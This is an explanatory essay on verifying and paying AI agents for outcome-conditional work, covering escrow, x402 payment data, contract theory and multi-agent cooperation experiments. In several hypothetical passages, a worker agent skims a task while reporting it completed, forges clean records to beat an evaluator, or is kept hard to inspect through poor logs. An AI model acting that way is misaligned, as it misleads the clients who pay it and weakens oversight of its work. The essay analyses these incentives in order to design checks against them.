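# Verifying What an AI Agent Did Before Paying It

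## What it takes to pay an AI agent for results

An outcome-conditional contract is an agreement whose payments depend on what someone later finds was done or happened. Examples include a lawyer's agreement to charge only for a win and a builder's agreement to receive the last instalment when an inspector approves the roof. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, have begun to hire and pay one another, and outcome-conditional contracts are an obvious way to set the terms. In June 2026 the card company Mastercard launched a service for small, fast payments among agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). Later that month the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payment themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*,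 2026). Fast payment is of limited use, however, to a client that cannot check whether the work deserved it.

### A ten-dollar job

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs to know which of its 200 supplier contracts renew automatically. It offers another agent $10 to read them all and return a list. Reading them costs the second agent $4 in computing, so it earns $6 if it does the work honestly. It could keep nearly the whole $10 by skimming, for example by reading only the passages that contain the word "renewal".

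The client is the agent or person that orders the work and pays for it. The worker is the agent that takes the job, called the "provider" in some payment protocols. The evaluator decides whether the list meets the agreed terms, and may be a person, a program, another AI model or a panel. The acceptance condition is the stated test that the list must pass before payment is due.

If the client pays first, the worker can keep the money without sending the list, and if the worker delivers first, the client can refuse to pay. Escrow addresses both risks by having a third party or a program hold the 10 dollars until someone establishes that the condition is met. The program is often a smart contract, which holds and moves money by fixed rules and runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes this arrangement for agents that hire other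 agents. The client deposits the payment in a smart contract, the worker submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the computation, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money, so neither agent has to trust the other.

That works where such a proof exists. It is much less clear how to prove cryptographically that a list of renewal clauses is complete, and a smart contract cannot inspect the company's files directly. It needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies it with a fact about the outside world, so the 10 dollars are only as safe as the oracle. To discourage lying, the rules may require the worker or the oracle's operator to post a bond, a deposit they lose if someone shows that they cheated or erred.

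### Four things the client might be paying for

"Results" could mean several things in this job. The action is reading the contracts, and the output is the list. The outcome the company wanted from the list is that no contract renews because someone overlooked it. The report is the worker's claim to have read all 200.

Careful work, a correct list and a good outcome can each occur without the others. A worker can read every page of the supplier contracts and still misjudge a badly drafted clause, while one who skims can return a perfect list if the suppliers all use the same heading. Even with a perfect list, the company can miss a renewal deadline because nobody sent the cancellation letter. The worker's report takes little effort to write and reads the same in all these cases.

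If the 10 dollars depend on the outcome, the worker may wait a year for the renewal dates to pass, and it bears the risk of the company's carelessness in the meantime. Payment for the output is quicker, but someone has to check the list. The worker can quote the clause for each contract on the list, and the client can look it up in a moment, but finding an omission requires reading the contracts that are not on the list. Payment for the action would suit the client well if it could watch the reading, but the reading happens on the worker's machine. Economists call this a hidden action, meaning a choice by the worker that the client cannot see and can only infer from results.

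### What the parties know and what they can prove

A week after delivery, the client opens contract 117 for another reason and finds an automatic renewal that the list omits. It sends the page to the worker, so both now know the list is wrong. In contract theory, a fact is observable if the parties to the agreement can see it, as they can here. It is verifiable only if one of them can prove it to the outsider or program that enforces the agreement, in this case the smart contract that holds the money.

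The smart contract has at most two messages to go on, one from a client who gains 10 dollars by calling the work bad and one from a worker who gains 10 dollars by calling it good. It can't distinguish a truthful complaint about contract 117 from an invented one. A term that pays "if the list is complete" is therefore unenforceable by itself, because the party that loses by the truth can deny it without consequence. Enforcement requires verifiable facts. Facts that are only observable still matter outside the contract, since a client that has seen the omission can decline to hire the same worker again.

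Which facts can be verified depends on how the agreement is enforced. A court can order a company to produce its files and can hear argument about what "automatically" means, but this costs many times the price of the job. A smart contract can establish for next to nothing that a file arrived before Friday noon, or that it matches a digital fingerprint recorded earlier. Arrival times, file formats and row counts are the cheapest facts to verify, but they are very weak evidence that anyone read the contracts. A client that bases its acceptance condition on them will end up paying an agent that only skimmed.

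### How an agent differs from a human contractor

People also hire one another on terms that nobody can fully verify, and this works because a human contractor usually has something to lose, whereas an AI agent has much less. Xu points out that an agent has no legal status of its own, that it cannot be shamed, jailed or meaningfully fined, and that the worst it faces for a breach is termination.

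An AI agent also usually owns little. Many agents control wallets, but the money in them is an allowance from a developer or an employer. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) treats it as a mistake to assume that corporate agents will need money of their own. If an agent's wallet holds 3 dollars, a 50-dollar penalty can recover at most 3 dollars from it. This is the reason for collecting a bond before the work starts.

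An operator can also copy an agent or restart it. The instance that skimmed the 200 contracts may have stopped running by the time the client complains, and a new copy of the same model has no record of the job unless the operator kept one.

New names are also cheap. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital identifier that suits disposable agents with temporary tasks, because anyone can derive it from a cryptographic key without registering. The paper also warns of Sybil attacks, in which one actor creates many false identities. Public registries have not solved this problem so far. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries, on several blockchains, in which agents record an identity and clients leave ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains up to May 2026 and put the median cost of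 fabricating or destroying a reputation at between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. If a worker can save 4 dollars by skimming, losing a name that costs a few cents to replace is a weak deterrent.

Tomašev and colleagues also note that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often cannot oversee them in real time. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the same problem with payments. The agent signs and an intermediary sends the transfer, with no stage for a confirmation step or a review queue.

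The party the law can reach is the person or firm that deployed the agent, filled its wallet or holds its keys. Finding that party may be hard, and a 10-dollar loss would hardly justify the search. Owners can declare in a public registry that an agent's address is theirs, but Hodge observes that the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it and most participants do not make one.

### How agents pay one another in 2026

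Much of the publicly visible traffic runs through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A buyer's software requests something from a server, the server returns a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee. Nearly all the money is USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a developer puts money in a wallet and the agent spends it on fresh web data, help from a stronger AI model or a security check of some code, without asking anyone to approve each purchase.

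Under the basic protocol, the buyer pays for a request without any test of the answer. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the facilitator passes the buyer's money to the seller and never returns it. A buyer that receives rubbish therefore has no remedy within the protocol. Sometimes the exchange also goes wrong. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found nine reports about payment among bug reports from agent software projects. In one case, a program kept finished work available after the payment had failed. In another, a server rejected a payment that the buyer had properly authorized.

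The size of this economy depends heavily on what one counts. The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain incubated by Coinbase, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. The firm's head of research told Grigera Naón that the trend is likely to be exponential.

The number of payments is a poor measure of trade. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth 44.1 million dollars. In 21.2 percent of cases, the payer and the payee were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8 percent moved within clusters of linked wallets, which may be fakery or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, and they put independent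 trade at no more than 20.3 million dollars, less than half the total. An operator can inflate the count at almost no cost because facilitators pay the transaction fees, which came to about 355,583 dollars for all 136.7 million payments.

Hodge also estimated how much of the trade comes from agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace on the blockchain. Starting from $52.7 million in trade on three blockchains since May 2025, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6 and 7.5 percent looked like the work of agents, or very roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The recent volume is $5,000 to $11,000 a month. These figures may be too low, because Hodge assumed that a real agent pays varying prices, so the test excludes an agent that buys one thing repeatedly.

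Whatever the true total, the typical purchase is tiny. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days to early August 2026, with an average value of 5.5 cents. At that price, a buyer can absorb the loss from a bad answer and try another seller, while paying a clerk to spend a minute checking it would cost more than the purchase. The contract-reading job costs about 180 times as much, which is roughly the price at which it becomes worth checking what the worker did.

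*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, cites an unaudited figure of more than 3 million dollars in deals between agents on the platform Virtuals, made without escrow or verification. That figure helped motivate ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a client using the standard funds a task, a provider performs it, and an evaluator decides whether the payment is released to the provider or refunded to the client.

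### Two ways to get the payment wrong

Any evaluator can mistakenly pay for bad work or refuse to pay for good work. Suppose a worker skims the contracts, and all the mistakes in its list are omissions. The evaluator checks ten entries on the list, finds every clause in the listed location, and releases the 10 dollars. Or suppose an honest worker lists a contract that renews unless one side gives 90 days' notice. The evaluator wrongly thinks a notice period means the renewal is not automatic, so it returns the money to the client. The worker has spent 4 dollars on computing, and the client keeps the list without paying for it.

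Paying for bad work and refusing good work hurt different parties by different amounts. A missed renewal can tie the company to an unwanted supplier for another year, and a 10-dollar refund, even if it came, would not make up for that. A wrongful refusal costs the worker the 10 dollars it had earned. Over many jobs, both errors also change how workers behave. If bad work is paid for as reliably as good work, a worker earns nearly 10 dollars by skimming and only 6 by reading, so workers probably won't read much. An honest worker does better to turn the job down when evaluators refuse good work more than six times in ten, because the average payment for reading then falls below the 4 dollars it costs. A client that acts as its own evaluator has a motive to refuse good work, because it then keeps both the list and the money.

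With the same evidence, an evaluator can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. If it requires the list to match a second reader's list exactly, it will catch more skimmers but also reject honest workers who interpreted a doubtful clause differently. If it tolerates five mistakes, it will accept those workers but also the luckier skimmers. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but on a job of this size it has to be cheap. Rereading all 200 contracts would cost the evaluator 4 dollars, as much as the worker spent reading them.

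## How contracts produce cooperation when actions are visible

An evaluator that always knew what a worker had done would never pay for skimming or refuse to pay for honest work. Several studies of contracts between AI agents assume this ideal, in which the program that moves the money can observe every action, and examine whether selfish agents then cooperate. The agents mostly do, both in theory and in experiments.

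### How one payment changes the choice

Suppose two agents each hold one unit of computing budget. Either can spend its unit to check the other's data, and a check is worth two units to the agent that receives it. If both check, each ends with 2. If neither does, each keeps 1. If only one checks, the agent that checks ends with 0 and the other with 3.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. Each party does better by not cooperating, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here an agent cooperates by doing the check and defects by skipping it. An agent always gets 1 more by defecting. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects.

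Suppose that before they play, the agents sign a contract requiring a defector to pay the other agent an amount t. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| Choices | Payoffs without a contract | Payoffs with a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 and 3 | t and 3 − t |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3 and 0 | 3 − t and t |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

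If its partner cooperates, an agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If its partner defects, the agent gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Once t exceeds 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so an agent doesn't need to trust its partner or guess what it will do. Both agents also have a reason to sign the contract, since each can expect 2 with it and only 1 without it.

The payment has to be binding, because an agent that only promises to compensate its partner afterwards can break that promise as easily as it can skip the check. Voluntary gifts during the game don't help either. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites a proof that gifts leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Without a contract, the checking game's only Nash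 equilibrium is for both agents to defect.

### A theorem for longer games

Christoffersen and colleagues introduce their result with this game, but they subtract 3 from every payoff and set the fine at 1.5. The result covers Markov games, which run over many steps. At each step, agents choose actions, collect rewards and move to a new state that depends on those actions. Later rewards count for less, discounted by a factor γ per step.

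In this framework, a contract is a rule that assigns a transfer of reward between agents to every combination of state and actions. The transfers always sum to zero, and the contract may include a payment on signing. One designated agent proposes a contract, and if any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. After signing, agents can still take any action, but the transfers change what each action earns.

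The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies that no agent would gain by departing from at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. Suppose all agents observe the state fully, and the proposer can choose contracts that attach any transfer up to R/(1 − γ) to any state and combination of actions, where R bounds the reward from a single step and γ is the discount factor. Then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the largest total reward the game allows. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the transfer limit 100 times R.

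In the proof, each agent can veto the contract, so each must receive at least what it would get without one. The proposer can therefore keep at most the largest possible total minus the others' fallback payoffs. In the checking game, for example, the largest total is 4 and the partner's fallback payoff is 1, so the proposer can get at most 3.

A suitable contract reaches that ceiling. It specifies the plan with the largest total reward and fines anyone who departs from it enough that no one gains by departing. Every other agent pays the proposer its entire gain from the contract at signing. In the checking game, a fine above 1 and a signing payment of 1 leave the proposer with 3 and the partner with 1.

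The partner then gains nothing by accepting, so it might veto. But the proposer could make accepting strictly better for the partner by lowering the signing payment slightly. If the partner vetoed only the exact contract, the proposer could always do better with a smaller reduction. It would then have no best offer, and there could be no equilibrium. The partner must therefore accept in equilibrium. The proposer also cannot reach its ceiling with a contract that wastes some of the total reward, because someone else would then get less than its fallback and veto.

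The outcome is efficient, but the proposer takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fairness could limit the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total payoff. The theorem also requires a single proposer. If two agents can propose at different times, one may first steer the game towards a state that improves its own fallback, and the paper gives an example in which the equilibrium then falls short of the highest possible total payoff. This seriously limits how well the theorem applies to an open market, where any agent can make an offer.

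Imposing the fines also requires knowing which agent departed from the plan. In general, this requires observing every agent's action. The states before and after each step are enough if deviations are detectable, meaning that following the plan and each agent's departure from it always lead to different states. Deviations are not detectable in the job of listing supplier contracts, because a worker that skims can return the same list as one that reads every page.

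### Agents that learn to use contracts

Learning agents may not reach the equilibria that a theorem describes, so Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. They used five games, including Cleanup, where agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but earn nothing for cleaning it. Under the contract, the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In Harvest, an agent pays a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple where few others are left to regrow. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance pays the cars ahead to let it through.

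The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents settled only the size of the payment. The comparison groups were agents trained separately, agents that could make gifts, and a single controller that chose all the agents' actions to maximize their total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts brought groups of all three sizes to the best total, while separate training and gifts did far worse. Ordinary training with contracts did poorly in harder settings such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because agents had to judge a contract before they had learned how to play under it. A second method first trained the agents under randomly drawn contracts, then taught them which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well as the single controller in nearly every version of the three complex games, and often much better.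 The exception was Harvest with two agents, where apples were plentiful enough that separate training did best. The controller is not a true upper limit, because the number of joint actions it has to explore grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The simulator added and subtracted the payments itself. An agent could not hide an action, dispute it or refuse to pay.

In a different approach, an outside party sets the contract. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "principal" that pays agents to act in its interest. With a single agent, the principal cannot see the agent's action and pays according to observable outcomes. With several agents, they let the principal see the actions and based payments on what all the agents did. They tested this version on the Coin Game, in which two players do best overall if each collects only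 coins of its own colour. The principal achieved the best possible total reward while paying out just over 30 percent of it. Spending the same budget as a fixed share of the total reward worked much less well, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

### Contracts compared with other ways to cooperate

Agents built on language models can read a contract without special training, so researchers can compare contracts to quite different arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released by the end of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was told to maximize its own points. The models faced four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a three-player game in which players contribute to a common pool, a price-cutting game, and a game in which a player entrusts money to a partner.

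Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism:

- Under repetition, the same agents met again and remembered recent rounds.
- Under reputation, agents met new partners and saw their records. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners.
- Under mediation, an agent could let a third party choose its action, by a published rule that depended on how many agents had delegated.
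- Under contracts, each agent proposed a payment or charge for every action. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect only if all of them signed it.

The scores in the table are earnings, not the share of agents that cooperated. A score of 0 is what agents earn when everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned most.

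| Mechanism | Average score, all six models | Average score after selection | Points in the prisoner's dilemma (maximum average 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | not tested | 1.36 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.321 | not tested | 1.41 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

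Contracts had their clearest advantage in the mixed population, which included weak and erratic models. After selection, repetition and mediation did as well as contracts. This fits the payoffs in the checking game, where a large enough fine makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. Repetition rewards cooperation only if the partner reciprocates. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, also often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so would have benefited them. Once a good contract was in force, deciding whether to cooperate took less reasoning than under the other mechanisms.

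Drafting a good contract was harder in some games than in others. In the common-pool game, 94 percent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In the entrusting game, only 50 to 67 percent of the proposals from each model except Claude did so.

A careless signer can also lose money through a contract. In the common-pool game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

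This way of making contracts doesn't guarantee cooperation either, even between perfectly rational agents. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, but rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues exclude such outcomes in their theorem by giving one agent the sole right to make an offer, but the resulting split is very unequal. Joint acceptance also matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails if each player commits to side payments on its own.

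The test program recorded each agent's action and applied the agreed payment. The models had to draft, choose and sign contracts, but they never had to verify what anyone had done.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

In *CoopEval* a contract was a short list of numbers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents negotiate terms in conversation and compared ways of recording what they agreed. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Moving onto a coloured square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it earns nothing.

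Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises are not binding, so a player may refuse to pay once it has what it needs. The experiment adds three kinds of contract. A coded contract lists squares and who will pay for them, and the program transfers the chips automatically. A natural-language contract keeps the negotiation as written, and a judge model reads it at every turn to decide whether it covers a move. A points contract divides the reward for reaching the goal.

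| Arrangement | Joint reward as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the goal | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Coded contract | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

The last column counts only promises that agents made outside the contract, because they could not break the coded terms. The coded contract hardly changed how often agents kept these promises. It helped mainly because agents made 38 percent fewer of them, so less depended on whether agents kept them.

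Contracts mattered most with an unreliable partner. In most games each model played a copy of itself, but Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other. When GPT-4.1 moved first without a contract, Qwen broke all 31 promises that came due, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points. With a coded contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 points, and Qwen's average rose from 8 to 47.

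Misreading was not the main cause of the poor result for natural-language contracts. The judge was wrong about only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved, although that count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Its task was easy because it only had to compare a visible move with an agreed set of squares, not assess the quality of anyone's work.

A contract with gaps can lead to worse results than no contract, even when the judge reads it correctly, because agents may rely on it instead of making the further deals they need. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. Agents with a coded contract proposed another 3.0 deals per game to make up the difference, while those with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4. When the latter declined to trade, they usually said the contract made trading unnecessary. Both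 players reached the goal in 46 percent of these games, compared with 61 percent without any contract.

On boards where only one player needed help, the player that could manage alone always opened the negotiation. Yet the coded contract raised the reward of the player that needed help by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the other player's reward, contrary to what the theorem would predict. The models seem to have settled for balanced deals when they could have bargained for more.

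Both players could see the board, each other's chips and every move. In one variation, neither player could see the other's position or chips during the negotiation, though the program that enforced the contract still had access to everything. This changed the terms the players agreed on.

### When the evaluator can be wrong

In all of these multi-agent experiments, the program that transfers the money has access to the true action. None of them tests what happens when it doesn't, so the following analysis is arithmetic on the checking game, not a finding from any of the studies.

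Suppose an evaluator inspects each agent's work and flags what looks like defection. A flagged agent pays its partner t. The evaluator flags a defector with probability p and wrongly flags a cooperator with probability f. Defecting still gains 1, but it raises the agent's expected payment from f × t to p × t. What the agent receives depends on whether the evaluator flags its partner, so that does not affect its choice. Cooperation is best only if (p − f) × t is greater than 1, which means:

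t > 1/(p − f)

With a perfect evaluator (p = 1 and f = 0), the fine only has to exceed 1, as before. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it must exceed 1.25. With p = 0.55 and f = 0.45, it must exceed 10, in a game where cooperation earns each agent 2. If p equals f, no fine works, because honest and dishonest agents are fined equally often.

Two honest agents still average 2 each under the larger fine, since each receives as much in fines as it pays in the long run. But in about a quarter of rounds an honest agent pays 10, receives nothing and ends with −8. Many agents could not pay that. For an agent with 3 in its wallet, p must exceed f by more than 1/3, for example 0.6 against 0.2. Contract theory has subtler ways than a flat fine to base payment on weak evidence, but they also depend on the evidence differing between honest and dishonest work.

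Forgery is a harder problem. Suppose the evaluator relies on a record that the agent supplies, and a defector can forge a clean one at a cost of k. Even if the evaluator never flags an honest agent, a defector will forge the record whenever that costs less than the fine. Cooperation then requires k to exceed 1, the gain from defecting, however large the fine t is, because a defector with a forged record never pays it.

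If the evaluator also makes false accusations, a larger fine makes forgery more attractive. An honest agent expects to lose f × t in fines, while a forger loses only k, so k must exceed 1 + f × t. With a fine of 10 and f = 0.45, k must exceed 5.5. In the supplier job, skimming saves the worker 4 dollars, so even an evaluator that never falsely accuses an honest worker needs evidence that costs more than 4 dollars to fake, and the worker's own report costs far less than that to fake.

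A large fine also gives the partner a reason to lie, because the partner receives it. If a false complaint succeeds with probability 0.45, a fine of 10 makes the complaint worth 4.5 on average, more than twice what cooperation earns. The contract could remove this incentive by destroying the fine or sending it to someone else. Honest agents would then still pay mistaken fines but no longer receive their partners', so each would expect 2 − f × t. This is more than the 1 they get without a contract only if f × t is less than 1. Since t must also exceed 1/(p − f), the evaluator has to flag defectors more than twice as often as it flags cooperators. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the smallest workable fine costs an honest agent about 0.125 per round, so signing is still worthwhile. With p = 0.55 and f = 0.45, it costs about 4.5, and both agents would be better off refusing to sign.

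## Bonuses, inspections and deposits when evidence is imperfect

In the checking game, anyone the evaluator flagged paid a flat fine. A client that hires a worker can also pay a bonus for a good result, inspect some of the work or hold a deposit. Economists analyse these choices with the hidden-action model, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) is one of that model's founding papers.

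In the model, a client offers a rule that sets pay according to the result. A worker that accepts chooses an action in private, and the action and chance together produce a result that both parties see. The client chooses the rule that is best for itself, subject to two constraints. The worker must expect at least as much as it could get elsewhere, and the action the client wants must be the one that pays the worker best. If the client could see the action, it could ignore the second constraint and pay for reading but not for skimming.

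### What a weak test costs

Suppose the client tests the list of renewing contracts against a few it already knows. A worker that reads everything passes with probability 0.9, and one that skims passes with probability 0.5. Reading still costs 4 dollars, and skimming, to keep the sums simple, costs nothing. If the client pays w for a pass and nothing for a failure, the worker expects 0.9w − 4 from reading and 0.5w from skimming. Reading is at least as good only if:

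w ≥ 4/(0.9 − 0.5) = 10

The client therefore expects to pay 9 dollars for work that costs 4. If skimming passes with probability 0.7, the bonus has to be 20 dollars and the expected payment is 18, even though honest work still costs 4.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general method. For each action it might want, the client finds the cheapest payments that make that action the worker's best choice. It then picks the action that leaves it with the most after payment. When the worker has only two actions, the cheapest rule pays for a single result, the one with the highest ratio of its probability under the wanted action to its probability under the other. Here that result is a pass, which is 1.8 times as likely from a reader as from a skimmer.

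The worker keeps 5 dollars of profit because the method assumes limited liability, meaning that payments to the worker can't be negative. If the client could charge 5 dollars at the start and then pay 10 for a pass, a reader would just break even, a skimmer would do no better, and the client's expected net cost would fall to 4 dollars. If the worker had only 3 dollars to pay at the start, that cost would fall only to 6.

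Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a client gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral worker, one that cares only about its average earnings, because the client can in effect sell the worker the whole result for a fixed price and let it bear the consequences. Sappington found in *Limited Liability Contracts* that this doesn't work when the worker's losses are capped. In most circumstances, the client then chooses less effort than would be efficient, because inducing more would cost too much in pay. With the weaker test, for example, a client that values a careful list at 15 dollars won't pay an expected 18 for it, even though the reading costs only 4.

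The exact minimum bonus can also fail if the client slightly underestimates how often skimming passes. If the client believes that skimming passes half the time and the true figure is 0.55, a bonus of 10 earns a skimmer 5.5 and a reader 5, so the worker skims. Dütting and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a general weakness of optimal contracts. A linear contract, which gives the worker a fixed share of the client's gain, is usually less profitable but more robust. They cite Carroll's 2015 theorem that linear contracts give the best guaranteed result when the client knows only some of the actions the worker could take. That would suit a client that cannot list an AI agent's possible shortcuts, but the contract needs a verifiable measure of the gain, which the supplier job lacks.

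### Which evidence is worth buying

Holmstrom's main result, now called the informativeness principle, is that basing pay on an additional signal can make both parties better off if and only if the signal carries information about the worker's action that the result doesn't already provide. Even a very noisy signal meets this condition if it is free. In his example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs, but the machine can also stop because of a part outside his control. If the contract distinguishes the two kinds of failure, he is paid more when the failure was not his fault, and any given level of effort costs less to obtain.

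By this standard, the worker's statement that it read all 200 contracts is worthless if readers and skimmers both write it. Rerunning the same automatic test is also worthless, but an independent second test with the same pass rates is valuable. A reader passes both tests with probability 0.81 and a skimmer with probability 0.25, so the bonus for passing both only has to be 4/0.56, or about 7.14 dollars. This lowers the expected payment from 9 dollars to 5.79. The client needs the second test only when the list passes the first, so it saves money if each second test costs less than about 3.57 dollars.

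Holmstrom assumed a worker who dislikes risk. The principle is weaker for a risk-neutral worker with limited liability, because the cheapest rule pays only for the result that is the strongest evidence of work. A new signal then saves money only if it creates a result that is even stronger evidence. Looking more closely at lists that failed the test may be informative, but it helps the client only if some of those lists are better evidence of reading than a pass.

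### Work that the test covers only in part

A bonus for correct entries on the list gives the worker no reason to look for the less obvious renewals. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which workers divide their attention among several tasks. Their first example is paying teachers for pupils' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but critics feared it would also take time from teaching writing and encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. The paper mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who improved her own rating in 1989 by giving pupils the answers.

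In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's propositions, a contractor remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the work is done, and work done without any care is worthless. The contractor will put in some effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. A bonus for punctuality would reward only speed, so the contractor would put no effort into care. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why penalties for delay are uncommon in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

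The proposition assumes that the worker will take some care without extra pay. A model that reads thoroughly from habits learned in training would fit this assumption. But if its operator has told it to use as little computing as possible, it will skim when paid a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One agent could earn a bonus for quoting renewal clauses correctly, while a second agent on a fixed wage looked for contracts the first had missed.

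### Random inspections and the worker's bond

The client can also inspect how the worker produced the list, for example by going through its logs. Suppose it pays w for the job and inspects with probability m, and that an inspection always reveals skimming. A worker caught skimming loses w and also its bond, b. Skimming saves 4 dollars and costs an expected m(w + b), so honest work requires:

m(w + b) ≥ 4

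The last column of the table assumes that an inspection costs 4 dollars, the price of rereading everything.

| Pay | Bond | Inspection probability needed | Client's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 11.60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.2 | 5.80 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.04 | 5.16 |

Higher pay can partly replace a bond, since a well-paid worker has more to lose. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, proved a version of this for a client that pays a share of its reward and inspects whether the worker took a costly safety step. A larger share reduces the inspections needed, and when inspections are more expensive, the client pays more and inspects less. In the supplier job without a bond, if an inspection costs 4 dollars, the client does best to pay 4 dollars and inspect every time. If an inspection costs 9 dollars, the client does better to pay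 6 dollars and inspect two-thirds of the time.

Fallah and Jordan also show that results alone may not be enough. If neglecting safety causes harm rarely enough, no share of the reward makes the safe action worthwhile for the worker, and the client has to inspect. In their model, a client with a limited inspection budget and workers that differed only in inspection cost left many of the expensive ones unchecked. Workers therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to inspect, which an AI agent's operator could do by keeping poor logs.

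In principle, the client could spend almost nothing on inspections, because, as Holmstrom noted, an arbitrarily small chance of a perfect check is enough to keep the worker honest if the penalty is large. A prize works as well as a penalty, so the client could inspect one job in a hundred, pay 400 dollars if the worker had read everything, and otherwise pay nothing. An honest worker would average 4 dollars a job, but hardly anyone would accept pay that arrives once in a hundred jobs. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) excludes such schemes by letting the client use an inspection only to withhold pay.

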